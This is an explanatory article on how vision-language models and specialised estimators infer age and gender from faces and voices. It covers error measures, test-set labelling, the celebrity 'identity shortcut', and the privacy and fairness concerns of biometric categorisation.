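# How multimodal AI systems infer age and gender from faces, bodies and voices, and what this means for privacy and fairness

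## What is being guessed, and how the guesses are scored

Age and gender estimation is the automatic inference of a person's age, and whether they are a man or a woman, from a photograph, video or voice recording. Panis and Lanitis (2015), in *An Overview of Research Activities in Facial Age Estimation*, date the growth of the field to 2004, when two public collections of face pictures with known ages appeared. For most of the time since, researchers have trained neural networks specifically for this task. General-purpose AI models such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini can now do it too, in response to a typed question. Websites use the estimates for age checks, and social scientists use them to describe the people who post on social media. The technique raises questions of privacy, because people may not know it is being used on them, and of fairness, because its errors affect some groups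 more than others.

Guessing the age or gender of a woman in a photograph puts her in a category that she shares with millions of people. Researchers call this attribute inference (deducing a personal fact that someone has not stated), and regulators call it biometric categorisation when the evidence is the body itself. Identification means putting a name to her, which requires something to match her face against, such as a database of named faces.

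A model can be bad at recognising people and still sort them well by gender. Elobaid (2026), in *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, asked four models for the age and gender of people in pictures, and separately asked whether two pictures showed the same person. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Omni gave the right gender for 95% of the people in one collection but judged only 70.5% of the face pairs correctly. Removing face recognition from a product therefore does not remove the sorting.

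### Age, sex and gender

Chronological age is the number of years since birth. Apparent age is the age other people would guess from someone's appearance. The two can differ by many years. Kuprashevich and Tolstykh (2023), in *MiVOLO*, showed 43 online workers a picture of the actress Marcia Cross, born in 1962, at an awards ceremony in 2015. Their guesses of her age were off by 16 years on average.

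A picture can hold more information about age than people can see in it, and software trained on recorded ages can estimate age more accurately than a human observer. Panis and Lanitis report that on one well-known collection of family snapshots, ten volunteers were off by 4.7 years on average and the best algorithm of the time by 3.17 years.

People often use "gender" to mean several things. Sex is a biological classification, usually recorded at birth. Gender identity is the gender a person knows themselves to be. Gender presentation is how others read a person's hair, clothes, make-up and face shape. A photograph shows only presentation. Kuprashevich and Tolstykh define their task as estimating biological sex, but they score the estimates against the votes of workers who looked at the same pictures.

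Gender labels usually record how a person's gender presentation looks to someone else. MIAP, a collection described in *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (Goyal, Romero Soriano and colleagues, 2022), makes this explicit by using the labels "predominantly feminine", "predominantly masculine" and "unknown". Most collections offer only male and female, which leaves no place for non-binary people. In *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI*, Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues (2021) asked participants for their gender, arguing that a person's appearance may differ a good deal from how they identify. Only 0.1% of the 3,011 participants, or about three people, chose "other", which is too few to measure anything for that group.

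Labelling by vote affects which people a test includes. Kuprashevich and Tolstykh collected ten votes per person and kept a gender label only if at least 75% of the votes agreed, which in practice meant eight of the ten. This rule excludes people whose appearance divides observers, so the gender scores of 97% and up that models get on this test apply to people whose gender observers largely agree on.

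### From picture to answer

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Its image encoder cuts the picture into small squares and turns each into a list of numbers describing its content. A connecting layer converts these lists into image tokens, which have the same form as the tokens, or word fragments, of the typed question. The language model then processes the image tokens and the question together and produces its answer, including any age, one token at a time. An audio-language model works the same way with recorded speech.

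A VLM can estimate age from a prompt alone, without first being trained on labelled ages, which researchers call zero-shot use. Kuprashevich, Alekseenko and Tolstykh (2024), in *Beyond Specialization*, asked several VLMs for the "perceived gender and estimated age" of the person in a photo. The age had to be a whole number from 0 to 130 and the gender male or female, so a typical reply was "female; 40". The prompt included a caveat that the reply might not match the person's actual age or gender identity. Only ChatGPT needed the full wording, and it still gave no answer for more than 21% of the pictures.

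A specialised estimator is a smaller network that engineers train on labelled pictures to output only age, gender or both. MiVOLO, built by Kuprashevich and Tolstykh, takes two crops from a photo, one of the face and one of the whole body, and scales each to 224 by 224 pixels. It divides the crops into squares of 8 by 8 pixels, combines information from both crops, and outputs three numbers, two for gender and one for age. It always gives an estimate and can do no other task. It needs little computing power, processing 971 pictures a second on one graphics processor. Kuprashevich and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a vision-language model could need thousands of times more computation.

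### Measuring the error

Suppose a system estimates the ages of five people, and a website wants to admit only those who are 18 or over.

| Person | True age | Estimate | Error | Admitted at 18? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 11 | +2 | No |
| B | 17 | 21 | +4 | Yes, wrongly |
| C | 19 | 17 | −2 | No, wrongly |
| D | 46 | 41 | −5 | Yes |
| E | 71 | 63 | −8 | Yes |

The standard measure is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance in years between estimate and true age, ignoring direction:

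MAE = (|error₁| + |error₂| + … + |errorₙ|) / n

The mean absolute error (MAE) here is (2 + 4 + 2 + 5 + 8) / 5 = 4.2 years. With the signs left in, the average error is −1.8 years, so this system guesses a little too young overall, which the MAE doesn't show.

Another common measure is the share of estimates within five years of the true age, also called the cumulative score at five, or CS@5. Elobaid uses this five-year threshold to count an age as correct. Four of the five people in the example qualify, so the share is 80%. The measure does not reflect how large the misses are. If the system had put E at 31, the share would still be 80%, but the MAE would rise to 10.6 years.

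An age check needs different measures, because it passes only people whose estimated age reaches a set threshold. B is a false positive, a person under the legal age whom the system passes. C is a false negative, an adult whom it turns away. The false positive rate is the share of minors who pass, here one of two (50%), and the false negative rate is the share of adults turned away, here one of three (33%). Neither rate can be calculated from the MAE. If the system had estimated B's age as 13 instead of 21, the error would still be four years and the MAE still 4.2, but no minor would have passed.

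With one assumption the MAE does yield a rough picture of the spread. Suppose the errors are unbiased (they average zero) and follow the bell-shaped normal curve with standard deviation σ. The average size of an error is then the integral of |e| against that curve, which comes to σ√(2/π), or about 0.80σ. Turned around:

σ = MAE × √(π/2) ≈ 1.25 × MAE

Real results fit this fairly well. NIST, the US standards agency, found in 2014 that the best algorithm in a test on 6 million pictures had an MAE of 4.3 years. The formula converts this to a standard deviation of about 5.4 years. With normally distributed errors, 65% of estimates would then fall within five years of the true age, and NIST measured 67%. On the same assumptions, about one estimate in twenty would be off by more than ten and a half years, and a 15-year-old would have a 29% chance of being estimated as 18 or older.

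The conversion doesn't work when the errors are mostly in one direction. A system that underestimated everyone's age by exactly 4.3 years would also have an MAE of 4.3, with no spread. Accuracy can also vary widely by age within the same overall MAE, so the figure for the 15-year-old holds only if the system is as accurate for teenagers as for everyone else.

Refusals also complicate scoring, because a missing answer has no error in years. Kuprashevich and colleagues dropped the pictures on which ChatGPT gave no answer, and they acknowledge that this helped it slightly because those pictures tended to be harder. Elobaid counts a missing answer as wrong, so the two methods would give the same model different scores.

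### The test sets

All these measures compare an estimate with a "true" age, and the test sets differ a great deal in where that age comes from.

The most reliable labels are recorded ages. FG-NET, the collection of family snapshots used to compare volunteers with algorithms, has them. For *AgeDB*, Moschoglou, Papaioannou and colleagues (2017) searched by hand for pictures of famous people whose captions gave the year, then subtracted the year of birth to get each person's age. Paid participants stated their own ages for Casual Conversations, by Hazirbas and colleagues at Meta, and for its larger second version, which Porgali, Albiero and colleagues (2023) recorded in seven countries and describe in *The Casual Conversations v2 Dataset*.

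Other datasets are labelled with human guesses, so they record apparent ages. Eidinger, Enbar and Hassner labelled the phone pictures in Adience by hand, with help from captions and other photos in the same album (*Age and Gender Estimation of Unfiltered Faces*). For *FairFace*, Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) had three online workers judge each face and kept a label if two of them agreed. Kuprashevich and Tolstykh built LAGENDA from ten votes per person pictured. They gave more weight to workers who did well on control pictures of known age, which cut the crowd's MAE from 4.77 years with a plain average to 3.47. The remaining error limits what the dataset can measure. In the 2024 comparison, an improved MiVOLO scored an MAE of 3.65 on LAGENDA, and at that level an error may come from the crowd's labels as easily as from the model.

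UTKFace, one of the most widely used sets, has the weakest labels. *Age Progression/Regression by Conditional Adversarial Autoencoder* (Zhang, Song and Qi, 2017) describes an early stage of the collection, when some faces came from older sets and others from web searches such as "teenager" or "15 years old". The ages of the web pictures came from the caption or from an age estimator. AICIP, the University of Tennessee laboratory that distributes the set, states that an algorithm called DEX estimated the labels and that a person then checked them. The ETH Zurich researchers who compiled *IMDB-WIKI*, a collection of half a million celebrity pictures, built DEX and tuned it on apparent ages. When Moschoglou and colleagues ran DEX on AgeDB, its MAE was 13.1 years. A good score on UTKFace therefore partly measures how closely a system agrees with DEX.

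| Test set | Who is in it | Age label | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| FG-NET | 82 people from newborn to 69, in 1,002 pictures, mostly scanned from private photo collections | Recorded | Panis and Lanitis |
| AgeDB | 568 famous people aged 1 to 101, in 16,488 pictures | Worked out from dated captions | Moschoglou and colleagues |
| Casual Conversations | 3,011 paid adults in five US cities, in 45,186 videos | Given by the person | Hazirbas and colleagues |
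| Casual Conversations v2 | 5,567 paid people in seven countries, in 26,467 videos | Given by the person | Porgali and colleagues |
| Adience | 2,284 people in 26,580 phone pictures from Flickr | Eight age groups, judged by hand | Eidinger and colleagues |
| FairFace | 108,501 faces, mostly from Flickr, balanced over seven race groups | Nine age groups, judged by online workers | Kärkkäinen and Joo |
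| LAGENDA | 84,192 people in 67,159 varied pictures, balanced by age and gender | Weighted average of ten guesses | Kuprashevich and Tolstykh |
| UTKFace | Over 20,000 faces aged 0 to 116, from older sets and the web | Estimated by DEX, then checked by a person | AICIP |

Several of these datasets are of little use for testing an age check at 18. Adience groups ages 15 to 20 together and FairFace groups ages 10 to 19, so their labels don't show whether people in those groups are under 18. The first Casual Conversations dataset includes only adults, so it can't be used to measure how often a check mistakes minors for adults. FG-NET and AgeDB include minors whose ages are known to the year, but FG-NET is tiny and AgeDB includes only famous people.

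### Why celebrities are a poor test

Photos of celebrities can be given good age labels, because celebrities' birth dates are public and press pictures carry dates. But Kärkkäinen and Joo point out that politicians may be older, and actors more attractive, than typical people, and that professional photographers usually take their pictures. The workers who misjudged Marcia Cross were looking at this sort of picture.

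A VLM's training data probably included many pictures of famous people alongside their names, so the model may recognise a face and return an age it learned for that person instead of estimating one from the image. This is known as the identity shortcut. Kuprashevich and colleagues chose LAGENDA over a celebrity dataset to avoid it.

Specialised estimators can also do better on people whose faces they saw in training. AgeDB has an average of 29 pictures per person, so a random split puts the same people in both the training and test sets. MORPH, a set of police mugshots, also has several pictures per person. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Age Estimation*, Paplhám and Franc (2023) looked at papers that used MORPH and found that only about 10% had kept each person's pictures in a single set. They did so in their own tests, and also tested each network on datasets it had not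 trained on. A network trained on CACD2000, a set of celebrity pictures, had an MAE of 3.96 years on other celebrities from that set and 17.45 years on FG-NET. Some of that gap surely comes from the many children in FG-NET, since CACD2000 has few, but a website's visitors would also differ from the celebrities in CACD2000.

Datasets that leave out celebrities usually lack true ages. To check that this had not misled them, Kuprashevich and colleagues gathered 104 pictures from social networks, mostly of people whose real ages they knew, and chose ones whose ages people tend to misjudge. The MAE of OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 4.07 years on a sample of LAGENDA to 6.07 on these pictures, and that of the improved MiVOLO rose from 4.33 to 6.26. The new pictures were both harder and better labelled, so either difference could explain the larger errors.

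## How a model turns a face into an age

Specialised estimators and VLMs both use the visible signs of ageing, but a specialised estimator calculates an age, while a VLM generates one as text.

### The signs of age in a face

In childhood, the main sign of age is the face's proportions. A baby has a large forehead, a small jaw and eyes that sit low in the head. As the child grows, the lower half of the face lengthens and the nose and jaw become more prominent. Once growth stops, skin and hair are the main signs. Fine lines around the eyes and mouth deepen into wrinkles, the skin becomes uneven and begins to sag, and the hair turns grey or thins.

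Children's faces change quickly and in much the same way, while adults' change slowly and depend on genes, habits and sun exposure. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (Athar, Koner and colleagues, 2026) describes SwinAge, an estimator built for Aadhaar, India's national identity programme, to flag people whose declared age doesn't fit their photograph. SwinAge's mean absolute error was 0.75 years for children up to five and roughly four years for people over 45.

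Much of the visible evidence of a person's age is around the eyes. *Age and Gender Estimation from Face and Ocular Smartphone Images* (2026) describes tests on the phone pictures in Adience, which are sorted into eight age groups. A network given only the two eyes chose the right group 59.0% of the time, compared with 57.6% for the best network given the whole face. The whole face gave slightly better results when answers one group off also counted as correct (95.2% against 93.1%). Another team reported 91.75% for whole faces, but some of the same people were in its training and test sets.

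Paplhám and Franc also found that a model can usually estimate age from a small part of the face almost as accurately as from the whole head. Estimates from a tight crop around the eyes and mouth were less accurate on all six datasets they tried, but on five of them the difference was a quarter of a year or less.

### Finding the face and encoding it

A specialised estimator begins by finding the face and putting it into a standard position. DEX (Rothe, Timofte and Van Gool, 2015), the algorithm behind UTKFace's labels, runs a face detector on copies of each picture rotated by up to 60 degrees either way, in steps of five degrees, and keeps the copy with the strongest detection. It then adds a margin of 40% of the face's size on every side, because including some of the surroundings improved accuracy, and scales the result to 256 by 256 pixels. Errors at this stage can be large. For example,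 if the detector picks out a face in the background, DEX estimates the wrong person's age.

SwinAge locates five landmarks on the face: the centres of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. It then rotates, shifts and scales the picture until these points match fixed positions in a small square as closely as possible. This alignment puts features such as the eyes in about the same place in every picture that reaches the network.

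The network then encodes the face as a list of numbers that describes its shape and texture. Engineers rarely train this part from scratch. Rothe and colleagues started with a network that could already tell objects apart, trained it on about 260,000 celebrity pictures with known ages, and finished with a small set of faces whose ages volunteers had guessed. Athar and colleagues started with a network that could already recognise faces. They kept its 28.9 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) fixed and trained only the 7.1 million that turn the encoding into an age. Training the rest as well improved the MAE by only 0.03 years.

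### From probabilities to an age

The simplest final layer outputs the age as a single number, which researchers call regression. DEX has 101 outputs, one for each age from 0 to 100, and converts them into probabilities that add up to 1. It then reports the expected value, which is the average of all the ages weighted by their probabilities:

estimated age = (0 × p₀) + (1 × p₁) + (2 × p₂) + … + (100 × p₁₀₀)

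Suppose the network looks at a woman's face and gives these probabilities, with zero for every other age:

| Age | Probability | Age × probability |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.10 | 3.40 |
| 35 | 0.20 | 7.00 |
| 36 | 0.30 | 10.80 |
| 37 | 0.25 | 9.25 |
| 38 | 0.15 | 5.70 |
| Total | 1.00 | 36.15 |

The most probable single age is 36. The expected value is slightly higher, at 36.15, because the ages above 36 have more total probability than the ages below it.

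Rothe and colleagues compared three ways of estimating age on 1,136 faces with apparent-age labels. The mean absolute error was 3.53 years for a network that output one number. A network with 101 outputs, one for each age, had an error of 3.35 years when it reported the most probable age and 3.22 when it reported the probability-weighted average. Without the celebrity pictures in the training data, the single number was best, with an error of 5.01 years against 6.08 for the weighted average. A network with 101 outputs needs many examples at every age.

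The expected value can be an age to which the network gave zero probability. If the network gives a face a probability of 0.5 for 16 and 0.5 for 24, the estimate is 20. Estimates near either end of the age scale are also pulled toward the middle. A newborn's estimate can't be below zero, so any uncertainty raises it, and the same effect lowers estimates for very old people.

Estimators that output one number also tend to guess towards the middle of the age range, because this keeps the average error down when the evidence is weak. Athar and colleagues found that SwinAge, one such estimator, guessed too high for people under 20 and too low for people aged 60 and over on all seven collections they analysed. On the Indian identity photographs, its guesses were on average 0.30 years too high for the younger group and 2.23 years too low for the older group.

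Some estimators output probabilities for a few age bands instead of single years. *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations* (2026) describes calculating an expected age from these probabilities by giving each band a representative age. If a face has a probability of 0.3 for 10–19, 0.6 for 20–29 and 0.1 for 30–39, and the representative ages are the midpoints, the estimate is 0.3 × 14.5 + 0.6 × 24.5 + 0.1 × 34.5 = 22.5 years.

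Age bands lose detail, but it is unclear how much this matters. In *Out of the box age estimation through facial imagery*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested four estimators that use eight or nine bands. Their mean absolute error averaged 15.00 years, against 8.52 for networks that output a single age. Ren and colleagues attribute the larger error to the bands, and calculate that eight bands covering ages 0 to 100 would cause an error of about six years even if the network always chose the right one. That seems too high, because eight equal bands are 12.5 years wide, and reporting the midpoint of the right band would give an average error of only about three years. Most of the 15 years probably has other causes, such as networks often choosing the wrong band.

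Another approach is to compare the face with others. The method that Sandhaus and Keller (2025) describe in *Relative Age Estimation Using Face Images* begins with an ordinary estimate, say 40. It then selects pictures of people known to be 40 who look similar to the person. A second network estimates how much older or younger the person is than each of them, and the method adds a weighted average of these differences to the first estimate. If the differences were +2, +1 and +3 years with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the final estimate would be 40 + 1.0 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 41.9. The second network's task is easier because it only has to judge differences of a few years.

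### What makes an estimator accurate

For a decade researchers published new training methods for age estimation, most of which scored better than the last. Paplhám and Franc tested whether the methods caused the improvement. They trained the same network on the same pictures with eight different methods, including plain classification, which has one output per age and ignores that 30 is closer to 31 than to 60. When they first pretrained the network on other pictures, no method was significantly better than plain classification. On the MORPH mugshots, all eight had mean absolute errors between 2.78 and 2.83 years.

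Other choices mattered much more, most of all which pictures the network saw before its main training. On CLAP2016, a set of fewer than 8,000 pictures from an apparent-age contest, plain classification had an MAE of 8.73 years with no pretraining, 5.96 after pretraining on pictures of objects, and 4.49 after further pretraining on celebrity faces with ages. Paplhám and Franc then switched to FaRL, a network pretrained on 50 million face pictures with captions, and the MAE fell to 3.38. FaRL did worse than the others on MORPH, perhaps because police mugshots look unlike pictures from the web.

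Resolution also had a strong effect. Increasing it from 64 by 64 pixels to 256 by 256 cut the MAE on CLAP2016 from 11.34 years to 4.49. The improvement on MORPH was smaller, from 3.33 years to 2.81. Higher resolution probably helps because much of adult age shows in fine skin texture, which small images lose.

The evidence on alignment is mixed. Paplhám and Franc list it among the factors that matter more than the training method, but in their tests the most careful alignment lowered the MAE by at most 0.19 years compared with a simple crop. Athar and colleagues found that alignment lowered it much more, from 3.77 years to 2.94. This is probably because they had frozen most of their network, which had learned from aligned faces and could not adapt to unaligned ones, while Paplhám and Franc let the whole network adjust.

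### Asking a vision-language model

A VLM needs none of these steps. To get a usable number, researchers ask for only an integer. In *VLAgeBench*, Sajib, Morol and colleagues (2026) asked for "a numeric value only" and told the models to give their best guess if they could not estimate the age. Ren and colleagues also set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, to zero. The model then writes the most probable token at each step, so its answer is closer to DEX's most probable age than to an expected value.

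Ren and colleagues suggest that VLMs learned to judge age from the captions of web pictures, where words such as "toddler", "college student" and "grandmother" roughly indicate age. They also suggest that VLMs use clothes and surroundings. Both ideas are plausible, but their experiments did not test either.

VLAgeBench covers three models from 2024 on two of the standard test sets:

| Test set | Model | MAE (years) | Average error with sign | Within five years |
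|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | GPT-4o | 4.93 | −1.36 | 66.4% |
| UTKFace | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.28 | +0.34 | 64.1% |
| UTKFace | LLaMA 3.2 Vision | 7.58 | +0.01 | 51.5% |
| FG-NET | GPT-4o | 3.73 | −3.27 | 74.8% |
| FG-NET | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.40 | −1.85 | 81.0% |
| FG-NET | LLaMA 3.2 Vision | 4.86 | −3.66 | 68.0% |

On UTKFace, LLaMA 3.2 Vision's guesses were almost perfectly balanced between too high and too low, but it still had by far the largest MAE. GPT-4o had an MAE of 3.73 years on FG-NET and an average signed error of −3.27, so underestimates made up about 94% of its total error in years. A systematic error like this is easier to correct than a random one, because a developer who knew about it could add a few years to each answer.

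All three models did better on FG-NET, which Sajib and colleagues attribute to its narrower range of ages. The labels may also play a part, since FG-NET uses recorded ages while the labels in UTKFace come from DEX.

### General models against specialised ones

VLMs have beaten specialised estimators in some tests and lost in others. The table gives the best result on each side in three comparisons.

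| Comparison | Pictures | Best VLM (MAE) | Best specialised estimator (MAE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuprashevich and colleagues, 2024 | 3,062 from LAGENDA | GPT-4o, 4.07 | MiVOLO, 4.33 |
| Ren and colleagues, February 2026 | 1,100 from eight datasets | Gemini 3 Flash, 4.32 | MiVOLO, 5.10 |
| Athar and colleagues, September 2026 | 283,515 Indian identity photographs | Gemma 4, 4.16 | SwinAge, 2.94 |

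In 2024, GPT-4o's MAE was only a quarter of a year lower than MiVOLO's, on a sample that left out the pictures GPT-4o had refused to judge. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-4V, did worse than MiVOLO, with an MAE of 4.66 years. Freely available VLMs did much worse unless they were trained for the task. When Kuprashevich and colleagues trained one of them, ShareGPT4V, on the pictures they had used for MiVOLO, its MAE on the sample fell from 7.16 years to 4.22 in less than half of one pass through the data.

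By February 2026, vision-language models (VLMs) estimated age more accurately than almost any estimator that a developer could download and use without modification. Ren and colleagues tested 12 VLMs and 22 specialised estimators. All 12 VLMs ranked in the top 13, along with MiVOLO, a specialised estimator that also uses the body and came third. The VLMs' mean absolute error averaged 5.65 years, against 9.88 for the specialised estimators, or 8.74 without the four that used age bands. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had an error of 5.21 years and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an error of 5.92.

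The comparison put specialised estimators at a disadvantage because Ren and colleagues could test only those with publicly available trained versions, so they had to drop 7 of the 29 they first considered. Published papers often report MAEs below four years, including one of 2.59 on MORPH, but those networks were trained on pictures from the same dataset used to test them. The sample was also small, with 100 pictures from most datasets and 400 from AgeDB.

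Athar and colleagues had 1.45 million identity photographs to train on, and training more than halved their network's error. Before any further training, SwinFace, the network they started from, had an MAE of 6.99 years on the Indian photographs, worse than all three VLMs in the test, which had MAEs between 4.16 and 5.14. After training on photographs from the same programme, the network's MAE was 2.94, better than all three. It also beat them on seven public datasets after training on each one.

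Part of SwinAge's lead may come from learning patterns specific to the records. The test calculates each person's "true" age from their declared date of birth, which is what the system is meant to check. Someone who has consistently lied about their age therefore counts as correctly labelled, and Athar and colleagues say that their accuracy figure measures agreement with the record. Still, SwinAge's lead over the VLMs on public datasets suggests that most of the benefit is real.

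A developer who has many labelled pictures like those the system will process should probably train a specialised estimator. Without such pictures, a good VLM will usually work better. The newest VLM in these comparisons is Gemma 4, from April 2026, and stronger models released since then may have narrowed the gap.

Speed, cost and privacy matter as well as accuracy. Ren and colleagues put the time per picture at 10 to 50 milliseconds for specialised estimators and one to five seconds for a VLM reached over the internet. Processing a million pictures would cost $200 to $1,000 with the VLMs and almost nothing with a specialised estimator on the developer's own computer. Using an outside VLM also means sending pictures of people's faces to another company.

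### The identity shortcut

Ren and colleagues found that the VLMs outperformed specialised estimators by the widest margin on two celebrity datasets, CACD2000 and IMDB-WIKI. They suggest that surroundings such as a red carpet help VLMs to judge age. Not every VLM has its largest lead on celebrities. GPT-5.2's MAE averages 4.83 years on the five non-celebrity datasets, slightly better than MiVOLO's 4.99. On the three celebrity datasets, GPT-5.2 does worse than MiVOLO, averaging 5.83 years to MiVOLO's 5.28.

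A VLM can also get a celebrity's age wrong because it recognises them. In *When a Zero-Shooter Cheats*, Imgrund, Hanfeld and colleagues (2026) studied this identity shortcut, in which a VLM gives a remembered age instead of judging the picture. Google's Gemma 3 gave the actor Will Smith's age as 50 in a picture of him at 32. The answer was close to his age when the model's training data ended. To work out his age from his identity, the model would also have needed to know when the picture was taken. Its answer was still 50 when the researchers covered the picture in heavy visual noise, but the same noise changed its answer for an unknown person from 25 to 60.

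Properly measuring how recognising a person affects a VLM's answers would require two copies of each VLM, identical except that one was trained without any information about the person pictured. That is impractical, so the researchers used MiVOLO as a stand-in for that copy, since its training pictures probably included few celebrities. Using CelebA, a collection of over 200,000 celebrity pictures, they measured how far each VLM's answers were from MiVOLO's, first on randomly chosen pictures and then on pictures where the VLM could correctly name the person. The first figure reflects ordinary disagreement between two different systems, and any extra disagreement in the second should come from recognising the person.

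Gemma 3's average disagreement was 4.39 years on random pictures and 5.55 on recognised people, so the estimated effect of the shortcut is 1.16 years. Gemini 3 Flash's figures were 3.03 and 4.48, an effect of 1.45 years. The effects for LLaVA 1.5, Qwen-VL 2.5 and Gemma 4 were between 0.25 and 0.41 years, too small to rule out chance. These estimates may be low, because a random sample of celebrities must include some that the model recognises. CelebA doesn't include ages, so the estimates measure how far the answers moved but not how much less accurate they became.

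Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 showed no effect (−0.07 years), but its estimates differed from MiVOLO's by almost eight years on both sets of pictures. Imgrund and colleagues think Qwen uses the shortcut on every CelebA picture, even when it gets the name wrong. If so, the comparison can't detect the shortcut in the model that uses it most.

### Errors on people the model can't know

A VLM may also mistake an ordinary person for someone famous. Imgrund and colleagues plotted the models' age errors on FG-NET, a dataset of family snapshots that show nobody famous. MiVOLO's errors had a single peak, as one would expect from a system that always uses the same method. The errors of Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 had two peaks, which suggests that these models sometimes used a different method. Imgrund and colleagues hypothesize that they were guessing that the face belonged to a particular person and giving that person's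 age.

As a network processes a picture and a question, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Imgrund and colleagues recorded the activations at the end of the question, before the model began its answer, and averaged them separately for people the model recognized and people it didn't. They could then check which average a new picture's activations were closer to.

The researchers also collected about 200 faces from drone videos that people had shared online after the models' training data ended. By this measure, Qwen 3.5 used the shortcut on 17.7% of these faces and Gemma 4 on 10.9%. On FG-NET, the share was about 1% for both. For Gemma 3 it was zero, even though its errors on FG-NET had two peaks, so either the measure misses some cases or the second peak has another cause.

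### Why famous faces make a model look robust

Robustness is how little an answer changes when the picture gets worse. Imgrund and colleagues added noise, blur, fog, snow and heavy compression, each at several strengths, and measured how much the estimates changed. The two specialised estimators they tested were about equally steady on every dataset. Most of the VLMs were much steadier on celebrities they recognised than on anyone else.

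Recognising a face takes less detail than judging its age. Blur removes fine wrinkles, which changes any estimate that relies on them, but a model that can still tell who the person is will recall the same age as before. Testing a vision-language model (VLM) on celebrities it recognises would therefore make it look much more reliable on poor pictures than it would be with ordinary users.

This distorts a benchmark more when the model recognises more of the people in it. AgeDB consists entirely of famous people, but most of the VLMs were about as unsteady on it as on FG-NET and the drone videos. The misleading steadiness appeared on the CelebA pictures that Imgrund and colleagues chose because the model could name the person.

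### Removing the shortcut

Imgrund and colleagues tried to remedy this with several prompts telling the model to ignore who the person is, including ones that asked it to concentrate on visual appearance, but saw no significant difference.

They then tried activation steering, which means changing a model's activations while it answers. They took the average activations for unknown people, subtracted the average for known people, and added three times the difference to the model's activations on each new picture. This pushes the model towards the state it is in when it recognises no one. Steering needs no retraining and hardly slows the model down. The table gives the MAE in years before and after steering.

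| Model | AgeDB, before | AgeDB, after | FG-NET, before | FG-NET, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 | 9.21 | 8.93 | 7.06 | 7.13 |
| Qwen-VL 2.5 | 8.94 | 7.78 | 9.03 | 7.02 |
| Gemma 3 | 8.48 | 8.01 | 8.36 | 6.24 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 13.52 | 10.72 | 8.80 | 7.17 |
| Gemma 4 | 6.50 | 6.73 | 5.23 | 5.08 |

Steering cut the MAE by 10.8% on average and by 25.4% in the best case, Gemma 3 on FG-NET. Two of the ten results got slightly worse. The second peak in the errors on FG-NET also shrank, which supports the idea that mistaken identities caused it.

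Gemma 3 gained the most from steering on FG-NET, even though by the activation measure it never took the shortcut there. Imgrund and colleagues found no clear link between how often a model took the shortcut and how much steering helped it. Steering may also be correcting some other fault, such as a general tendency to guess too high or too low. The improvement was very small for Gemma 4, the most accurate of the five models, so steering may help less as models get better.

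Steering requires access to a model's activations, which companies such as Google and OpenAI don't give to users of their best models. Only Google could apply this remedy to Gemini 3 Flash, which showed the largest effect in the CelebA test. Imgrund and colleagues studied only age, but they expect to find similar shortcuts when models infer gender, height or weight.

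## Age ranges and round numbers in the answers

When asked how old a person in a photo looks, AI assistants often give a range, such as "late twenties to mid-thirties". Researchers usually ask for a single whole number instead, so most published error figures don't measure how accurate these ranges are.

### Why assistants answer in ranges

One reason is that a person's age can't be determined exactly from a photograph. Foitos, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Disentangling Model and Human Data Uncertainty in Apparent Facial Age Estimation*, used 7,591 pictures, each with age guesses from about 38 people. They put the standard deviation of the guesses about a single face at roughly 4.2 years. If the guesses follow a bell curve, about a third of them would be more than 4.2 years from the average for that face. In the paper's examples, people disagreed more about a child and about older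 faces than about a young adult.

They distinguish this disagreement from the uncertainty that comes from a network having seen too few pictures. When they trained networks on larger shares of the data, that uncertainty generally shrank, while the disagreement stayed about the same. Better models should therefore be able to give narrower ranges, but the disagreement limits how narrow those ranges can be.

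Models probably learn phrases such as "in her thirties" from their training text, because captions and stories often give ages in decades. Tact may also play a part, because companies train assistants partly on human ratings, and raters may prefer a vague answer to a precise one that could offend. Nobody seems to have run an experiment that separates tact from real uncertainty about a person's age.

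The age range a model gives may reveal little about its accuracy. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues generally that a language model learns how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right. A model may answer "late twenties to mid-thirties" just because people usually write that about a similar face.

### Answers that pile up on a few numbers

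Models can still favour certain ages when asked for a single number. Elobaid gave four models pictures of 120 people from each age group in the first Casual Conversations dataset, asked for a number from 15 to 80, and counted answers within five years as correct. The table shows each model's most common answer for each group and the share of people given that answer.

| True age | Phi-4 Multimodal | Qwen 2.5 Omni | Gemma 3n | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
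|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 30 (53%) | 30 (49%) | 25 (54%) | 26 (48%) |
| 30–39 | 30 (68%) | 30 (68%) | 35 (39%) | 43 (23%) |
| 40–49 | 30 (48%) | 45 (38%) | 35 (22%) | 43 (28%) |
| 50–59 | 50 (45%) | 45 (50%) | 55 (39%) | 54 (20%) |
| 60–69 | 50 (43%) | 60 (38%) | 60 (29%) | 67 (18%) |
| 70 and over | 60 (63%) | 60 (65%) | 65 (39%) | 67 (27%) |

Phi and Qwen both answered 30 for 68% of people in their thirties and for about half of those under 30. Phi also answered 30 for 48% of people in their forties, an error of at least ten years.

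The models did worst on people aged 70 and over. Qwen's answer was within five years of the person's age for only 8% of them, Phi's for 13%, Gemma's for 32% and Gemini's for 40%. Phi and Qwen most often answered 60 for this group, which is at least ten years too low. Across all ages, Gemini was within five years for 54% of people, Gemma for 51%, Qwen for 39% and Phi for 33%.

Under the five-year rule, a model can score well on one age group by giving the same answer every time. A program that answered 35 for every picture would be correct for everyone in their thirties and almost nobody else. Gemma 3n did something similar on the second version of Casual Conversations. It answered 20 for 98% of people aged 18 to 29 and scored 97.5% on that group, which is possible only if nearly all the people sampled in that group were 25 or younger. It also answered 20 for 51% of people in their thirties,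 and its accuracy for them was 45%.

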